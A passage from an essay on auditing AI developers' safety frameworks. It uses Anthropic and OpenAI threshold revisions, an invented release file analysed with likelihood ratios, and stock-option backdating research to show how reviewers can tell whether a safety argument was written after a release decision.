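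Anthropic then redefined this threshold twice in under five months. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI abilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. That is harder to meet, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold wouldn't be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

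Anthropic's disclosure in November counts against something a reviewer would have had reason to suspect in July, that the company was changing the threshold so that its own models would not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Since July, the definition had counted expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic was applying its own definition even though the result was unwelcome.

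The answer may have had less effect on Anthropic than it seems. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic doesn't think that model met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the company's progress. Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model over the threshold. On a literal reading, the announcement to investors alone wouldn't trigger one. A company also has legal reasons to be frank in a prospectus, so the announcement is weaker evidence of how it would judge a release.

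UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic is considering a further update to keep humans in control of model development. Any such update would come after the November finding. That order will matter little if the update adds requirements, but if it removes some, readers should want to see how the finding would have been assessed under both versions.

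Under its own procedure, Anthropic could change a standard after the results are known. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and they also approve risk reports and the release plans that follow from them. The board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic may publish the change on the day it takes effect. A notice period of, say, 60 days would make it much harder to adjust a standard for a particular launch, although the company would need an exception for urgently tightening a standard.

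*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. On February 19, 2026, the company set a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of outside bounty hunters. Anthropic says it achieved this on October 6. Because the February wording is still available, readers can compare this claim with the original goal, as they could with a registry entry.

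### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second on April 15, 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it updated the framework to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most, strengthen the requirements for reducing them and give staff clearer guidance.

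OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it dropped its persuasion category. The timing looks suspicious, but the earlier results don't show that persuasion was about to block the models. In December 2024, OpenAI had rated o1 "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have prevented its release. The best evidence would be o3's persuasion results from before April 15, if OpenAI has any. A "high" score would suggest that the company dropped the category because of the result, while another "medium" would make its explanation more believable.

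*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Eight days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines that level. OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, and that it was tightening its standards generally, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal).

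In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said that Astra met the critical threshold under the existing framework and needed stronger safeguards. It could have finished rewriting the framework first and judged Astra by the new text, so it is unlikely that it had started the rewrite to avoid that label. The changes it had made by then were also expensive, with Constantin putting the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

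In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the November 18 statement that also explained the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases since the Hugging Face attack in July and now required stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. The model missed OpenAI's standard, but OpenAI didn't date each new requirement, so a reviewer can't tell whether it set that standard before the September tests or in response to them. This uncertainty does little to weaken the argument for delay when the new standard is stricter, but it would matter if OpenAI later relaxed the standard and then released the model.

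## How much the order of records can prove

A release file rarely contains a decisive record, such as an e-mail from an executive admitting that the safety argument was for show. A reviewer is more likely to find several weak signs, each with a possible innocent explanation. She can combine them if she estimates how much each should change her mind and avoids counting the same fact twice.

### An invented release file

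Suppose a company releases a model on September 15. The main danger is that it might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company's published safety argument calls this risk "very low". A reviewer obtains ten dated records:

| Date | Record | Best source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | The product schedule gives September 15 as the launch date | Version history |
| July 20 | The safety team plans a biology test and counts any score above 30% as a failure | Outside adviser's copy |
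| August 3 | The company signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery | Customer's copy |
| August 20 | The model scores 26% in the biology test | Server log |
| August 22 | First draft: the risk is very low because the model passed | Version history |
| August 25 | A staff biologist comments that the test left out the hardest laboratory step | Version history |
| August 29 | Second draft: the risk is very low because a filter blocks dangerous questions | Version history |
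| September 2 | The executive approves the release | Minutes |
| September 9 | Staff finish the final version and send it to an outside evaluator | Evaluator's e-mail |
| September 15 | The model becomes available | Public announcement |

She suspects that the executive had in effect decided before August 29, and that staff then looked for a new reason to support the launch. Before examining the records, she puts the probability that the argument was assembled after the decision at 20%. This is a guess, because nobody has counted how often this happens at AI companies.

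She then applies the tests from the earlier sections one at a time. For each result, she estimates how often she would see it if the argument were post hoc, and how often if the argument had informed the decision. She divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 should make her more suspicious, a ratio below 1 less so, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

| Test | What she finds | If post hoc | If it informed the decision | Ratio |
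|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between drafts | The writers replace their main reason and stay just as confident | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Date of the final version | Staff finished it a week after the approval | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Approval minutes | They mention the safety argument but none of its findings | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Earlier commitments | The late-delivery penalty doesn't apply if the model fails a safety test | 40% | 40% | 1 |
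| Changes of standard | The limit is still 30% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The new reason gets the highest ratio because the July plan doesn't mention the filter, so staff may have turned to it only when they needed it. The unchanged limit provides no reassurance here because the model passed, so even a company determined to launch had no reason to move the limit.

To combine the ratios, she converts 20% into odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The odds become 12 to 4, or 75%. Counting files gives the same result. Out of 1,000 files, 200 would contain post hoc arguments, and about 27 of these would show all three signs, as would 9 of the other 800. So about 27 of the 36 files with all three signs, or 75%, would contain post hoc arguments.

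This assumes that the signs are independent. But if everyone was rushing to meet the launch date, the rush could explain both the late final version and the brief minutes, and the reviewer should count them as one sign. The combined ratio then falls to 3 × 2 = 6, and the probability falls to 60%.

She can check for a rush by reading the minutes of unrelated decisions from the same week. The brevity of the release minutes is a separate sign if the minutes of a decision about office leases run to three pages, but probably not if all the minutes that week are brief.

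The result also depends on the starting probability. A combined ratio of 6 should move someone who began at 5% to 24%, and someone who began at 50% to 86%. The reviewer should therefore publish the ratio along with her percentage, so that readers can apply the ratio to their own starting probability.

### Backdated stock options

A company can usually explain one odd date, but many dates that are odd in the same way are much harder to explain. Researchers used such a pattern to show that American companies had been backdating executives' stock options. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A company can make the option more valuable by picking a day from the past few weeks when the price was low and putting that date on the grant.

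Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, examined 5,977 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. He compared each company's share returns with those a standard model predicted from market-wide movements. Around the 1,668 grants that he could tell didn't follow a yearly schedule, the shares did about 3% worse than predicted over the 30 trading days beforehand and almost 4% better over the 30 days afterwards. Around the 1,426 scheduled grants, they did only about 1% worse beforehand and about 1% better afterwards.

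Executives could have produced some of this pattern without false dates, by granting options just before they announced good news. Lie therefore looked at the part of the return that came from the market as a whole, which executives are unlikely to be able to predict. He compared each grant with five random dates for the same company and found that this part also tended to be low before unscheduled grants and high after them. He found no significant effect for grants made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, where there was little freedom to choose the date.

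He concluded that companies must have chosen at least some dates afterwards, unless executives were remarkably good at forecasting the market. But he warned that this was hard, if not impossible, to prove for an individual grant.

A change in the law then provided a better test. Companies had often reported grants months after making them, but from August 29, 2002, executives had to report them to the SEC within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared unscheduled grants before and after the change. Among large companies, the average unexplained stock gain on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%.

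Executives might also have become more careful after the scandals at Enron and other companies. That would not explain why the pattern after the change still depended on how quickly they reported:

| Trading days from grant to report | Grants | Unexplained return, 30 days before | Unexplained return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or less | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two | about 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
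| Three | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The figures in the top row are too small to distinguish from chance. Those executives reported their grants almost immediately, so they had little opportunity to look back for a better date.

In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. With honest dates, a share should do better after the grant than before it about half the time. With manipulated dates, they assumed that it always would. If *q* is the fraction of grants after which the share did worse, the fraction with manipulated dates is

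*p* = 1 − 2*q*.

For unscheduled grants at the market price, they estimate this at 23.0% before the rule and 10.0% after it. The formula also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but these were probably rare, because the estimate was only 0.3% among all grants that executives reported within a day.

The formula also shows that one grant proves little. A share always does better after a manipulated grant and half the time after an honest one, so a favourable date has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability from 23% to only 37%. Six favourable dates in a row have a combined ratio of 64 and would raise it to 95%, if a dishonest company manipulated every grant. Heron and Lie found that companies didn't, so the real figure would be lower.

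In *The Perfect Payday*, a Wall Street Journal article, Forelle and Bandler (2006) examined the dates of option grants to individual executives. All six grants to the head of Affiliated Computer Services from 1995 to 2002 were dated just before a rise in the share price. Forelle and Bandler put the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 300 billion. The executive denied any backdating and called the dates "blind luck", but a company spokeswoman said the company had granted options when the price dipped.

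The consultants Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues point out that such calculations assume companies pick grant dates at random. The figure of one in 300 billion is therefore strong evidence against luck, but not against a policy of granting options after the share price falls. Such a policy would explain why prices were low on the grant dates, but not why they rose so reliably afterwards, because nobody can tell on the day whether a fall has ended.

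Reviewers of AI releases can count how often a finding changed a release. Suppose one in five releases normally produces a test result bad enough to require a delay or another safeguard. A company that acted on its results would have a 3.5% chance of completing 15 releases without a change. Such a record could still have an innocent explanation, since a careful company may fix most problems before it schedules a release. Reviewers should look for changes at that earlier stage before drawing a conclusion.

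Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so 15 releases would take about four and a half years. Smaller approvals, such as those for staff access or trusted testers, would give the reviewer more cases sooner. A new rule could also help, as one did with stock options. If regulators required developers to file their safety arguments within two days of approval, researchers could check whether last-minute changes of reasoning became less common.

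### False alarms

Heron and Lie's figures let us estimate how often late reporting, a real warning sign, misleads. Of the 6,494 unscheduled grants made at the market price after the 2002 rule, executives reported 1,492 late. The study's estimates imply that companies had manipulated about 300 of the late grants and 350 of those reported on time. Lateness was a useful sign, because 46% of manipulated grants were late compared with 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. But roughly four out of five late grants had not been manipulated. Some executives probably procrastinated or didn't hear about the grant straight away.

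The ratio happens to be close to the 2 that the reviewer assigned to the late final version. Stock options are too different from safety arguments for her to use the figure, but the example shows that a sign can be informative and still have an innocent explanation most of the time.

With AI releases, parallel drafting is probably a common cause of false alarms. Staff often start writing while the tests are still running, because waiting for each step to finish would delay the launch. A reviewer may then find a draft from August 10 that calls the risk acceptable, although the test ended on August 20. She should check what the writers did when the score arrived. If the draft had a blank for the score and an alternative conclusion in case the model failed, they hadn't yet settled on a conclusion. Drafts for other releases can show whether the company always works this way.

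Late write-ups also cause false alarms. In the invented file, the final version would be much less suspicious if the executive's calendar showed an hour-long briefing on the filter on September 1. Staff would then have spent the following week writing up what she had already heard.

The most harmful false alarm would be one raised against a safety case that engineers rightly began early. Near the start of development, engineers who follow the advice of Feakins and colleagues will write down the claim that the system is safe enough, then spend months collecting the evidence. The conclusion therefore comes before the evidence even at the most careful company, as it does at one that has already decided to release. A reviewer who treated this order as a warning sign would penalise good practice.

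In a proper early safety case, the engineers present the safety claim as something they still have to show, and list the evidence they lack and the results that would count against it. When a bad result arrives, they change the design or weaken the claim. If an early safety case called for 40 pieces of evidence and all 40 turned out favourable, the reviewer should ask whether anyone dropped unfavourable results.

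Screening more companies also produces more false alarms. CJR's *WSJ Back to the Backdating Scandal* (2009) describes a study of about 4,000 companies that identified 141 as highly likely to have backdated options. Only about fifty had a previously reported link to the practice. The others may have escaped earlier investigations, but some may have been innocent. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest companies would flag about 40 of them in a group that size.

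### Misses

More than half of the manipulated grants in Heron and Lie's later sample were reported on time. An executive could still look back two days, choose the lower price and meet the deadline. A reviewer who examined only the late grants would have missed these.

A safety argument can likewise be on time and still have no influence, as in the earlier example of the overridden check. If two executives agree in May to launch in September whatever the tests show, and tell nobody, an honest safety team can still produce a file with every record in the right order. The reviewer's calculation doesn't include this possibility.

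If she found none of the three signs in a file, the probability that the argument was assembled afterwards would fall from 20% to about 6%, by her estimates. She still wouldn't know whether the executives would have launched after a bad result. To learn that, she would need evidence of how they had responded to bad results, or a witness to the dinner.

Some decisions in the options scandal left little or no paper. According to Forelle and Bandler, the insurer UnitedHealth let its chief executive choose the dates of his own grants by "oral notification" to the chairman of the compensation committee. The company called its process appropriate, and a member of the committee denied that it had backdated the largest grant. But when someone makes a choice orally, no document has to record the date. Lawyers also told the reporters that directors at another company seemed to have approved paperwork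 with the grant date left blank. An executive at an AI company could similarly sign an approval that doesn't identify the version of the safety argument, and staff could attach a better version later.

Records can also be false. The SEC's *Nancy R. Heinen* alleges that Apple's former general counsel signed minutes of a special board meeting on October 19, 2001, that never took place. The minutes recorded a grant of 7.5 million options to Steve Jobs, which the SEC said Apple made in December, when the share price was higher. According to the SEC complaint, Heinen was responsible for preparing and certifying the board's minutes, so anyone who relied on them would have found a decision, a date and the right signature. She settled the case for $2.2 million and Jobs was never charged, according to ABA Journal's *Ex-Apple GC Settles SEC Case for $2.2M, Wants to Seek Social Justice*.

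### When developers know what reviewers look for

Once reviewers examine the order of records, developers have a reason to tidy the records without changing how they decide. Executives adapted in a similar way after the options scandal. Many companies began to grant options on fixed dates, which made backdating impossible. But Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, found that some chief executives then manipulated the share price instead of the date, pushing it down before the grant, partly by changing what their companies disclosed and when.

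The easiest response is to write less down. According to Truth on the Market's *SEC takes a bite of the Apple* (2007), the SEC also alleged that Apple's general counsel left information out of some minutes so that the auditors wouldn't notice the backdating. That alleged omission was meant to hide something, but honest staff may also write less if they fear that a reviewer will misread a blunt comment. In the invented file, the biologist's comment warned colleagues about a gap in the test. If she had kept quiet because outsiders might read it, the file would have looked better, but the company would have known less about the danger. Judge Kleinfeld made a similar prediction about officials in the whale case.

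With more effort, writers could stage the drafts by putting an objection they can already answer into the first and answering it in the second, so that the argument seems to have developed under criticism. No published study shows AI developers doing this. A genuine objection usually leaves traces outside the drafts, such as messages between colleagues, a bill for another test or a delay in someone else's work, while a staged one may leave none.

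If every dishonest company learned to remove the three signs from its files, the signs would appear more often in the files of honest companies. A reviewer who kept using the old ratios would then be most suspicious of honest companies with untidy records. She should revise her ratios as companies adapt, and give more weight to signs that are hard to fake.

The options cases suggest that records are hardest to manipulate when an outsider receives them quickly. Apple's general counsel first considered August 29 as the date for a grant, according to Fortune's *SEC sees Apple backdating as one woman fraud spree* (2007), which quotes the SEC's complaint. By mid-December she had decided that this date wouldn't survive scrutiny, because the financial year had ended, the auditors hadn't received the information and the SEC's filing deadline had passed. She sent the head of the compensation committee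 a spreadsheet of share prices and suggested later dates. The outside deadlines ruled out one false date but left others available.

Heron and Lie recommended that executives report grants on the same day or the next. Similarly, an AI company could send each draft to an outside custodian on the day staff finish it. The custodian could protect candour by keeping the drafts sealed and opening only those a reviewer selects. But the very low estimate for grants reported within a day may partly reflect the kind of company that chose to report so quickly. A compulsory rule might work less well, because companies that wanted to cheat would look for another way, as some did with fixed grant dates.

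Surprise sampling makes it harder to stage records. If a company makes 12 approvals in a year and stages the files for four of them, a reviewer who picks three of the 12 at random has about a 75% chance of picking at least one staged file. The company should learn which approvals she has picked only after they have happened, and should hand over the records within a day or so, because with a month's notice staff could improve any file she picked.

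Gomez and colleagues include unscheduled reviews and continuous auditing among the options for an AI company's internal audit team. They expect governance audits, which cover areas such as release approvals and the escalation of concerns, to cost less and disrupt launches less than audits of the models. That makes it more practical to sample approvals frequently than to retest models frequently. They also warn that wider access to technical information increases security risk, so an auditor may have to read some records in a controlled setting or for a limited time.

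Interviews can uncover decisions that nobody wrote down. They work best if the reviewer speaks to people separately and asks open questions before showing them the file. For example, she could ask the executive, the head of testing and the minute-taker what result would have delayed the launch. If all three name the same limit, it was probably real. Differences can also be revealing. The explanations from Affiliated Computer Services differed, with one citing luck and another a policy of granting options after the share price fell. People misremember, and after a successful launch they may sincerely believe they were more cautious than they were, so the reviewer should check their answers against any records.

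### What the reviewer should report

A reviewer who writes only that an argument "appears post hoc" gives readers no way to judge the claim and the company no clear way to answer it. Suppose she reads the minutes of two unrelated decisions from the first week of September and finds them equally brief. Her report on the invented release could then contain the following:

| Part of the report | What she could write |
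|---|---|
| Finding | Staff finished the published argument a week after the approval of September 2. They had probably chosen its main reason, the filter, after the executive had in effect decided to launch. |
| Confidence | The late completion is almost certain, because the evaluator's e-mail and the version history agree. The probability that the argument was post hoc is about 60%, from a starting estimate of 20% and a combined ratio of 6. |
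| Innocent explanations tested | The filter was part of the plan all along: unlikely, since the July plan doesn't mention it. Everyone was in a hurry: plausible, so the late text and the brief minutes count as one sign. |
| Records not seen | The executive's calendar and messages from August 20 to September 2, and the logs of any filter tests. The company said the messages no longer exist and didn't explain why it withheld the rest. |

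The finding refers to one version of the argument and one approval, and it separates what the records establish from what the reviewer infers. The company can hardly dispute that staff finished the text on September 9, but it could reasonably dispute the 60%.

A reviewer should list the missing records, even when the finding is favourable, so that readers can judge how far to trust it. METR did something similar when it described what Anthropic had let it see and publish. The reason for each gap also matters. A refusal to show the executive's calendar would matter more than the routine deletion of old messages.

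The reviewer should say which record would change her mind and give the company a chance to produce it before she publishes. Suppose the company finds an e-mail of August 28 in which the executive told the product team to move the launch if the filter failed its test. If such an e-mail is six times as likely to exist when the argument informed the decision, the likelihood ratio is one-sixth, and the probability that the argument was assembled afterwards drops from 60% back to 20%. The reviewer would first have to check the e-mail's date against the product team's own copies, since the company would have a strong reason to create it later.

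At 60%, she would be wrong about two companies in every five, which is far too often to accuse anyone of deception. But 60% is enough to justify asking for the calendar and the filter logs, and interviewing the executive. If the company supplies so little that she can't estimate the ratios, she should report that she can't tell from the records. A statement that she "found no evidence" of a post hoc argument would be true, but many readers would take it as clearing the company.
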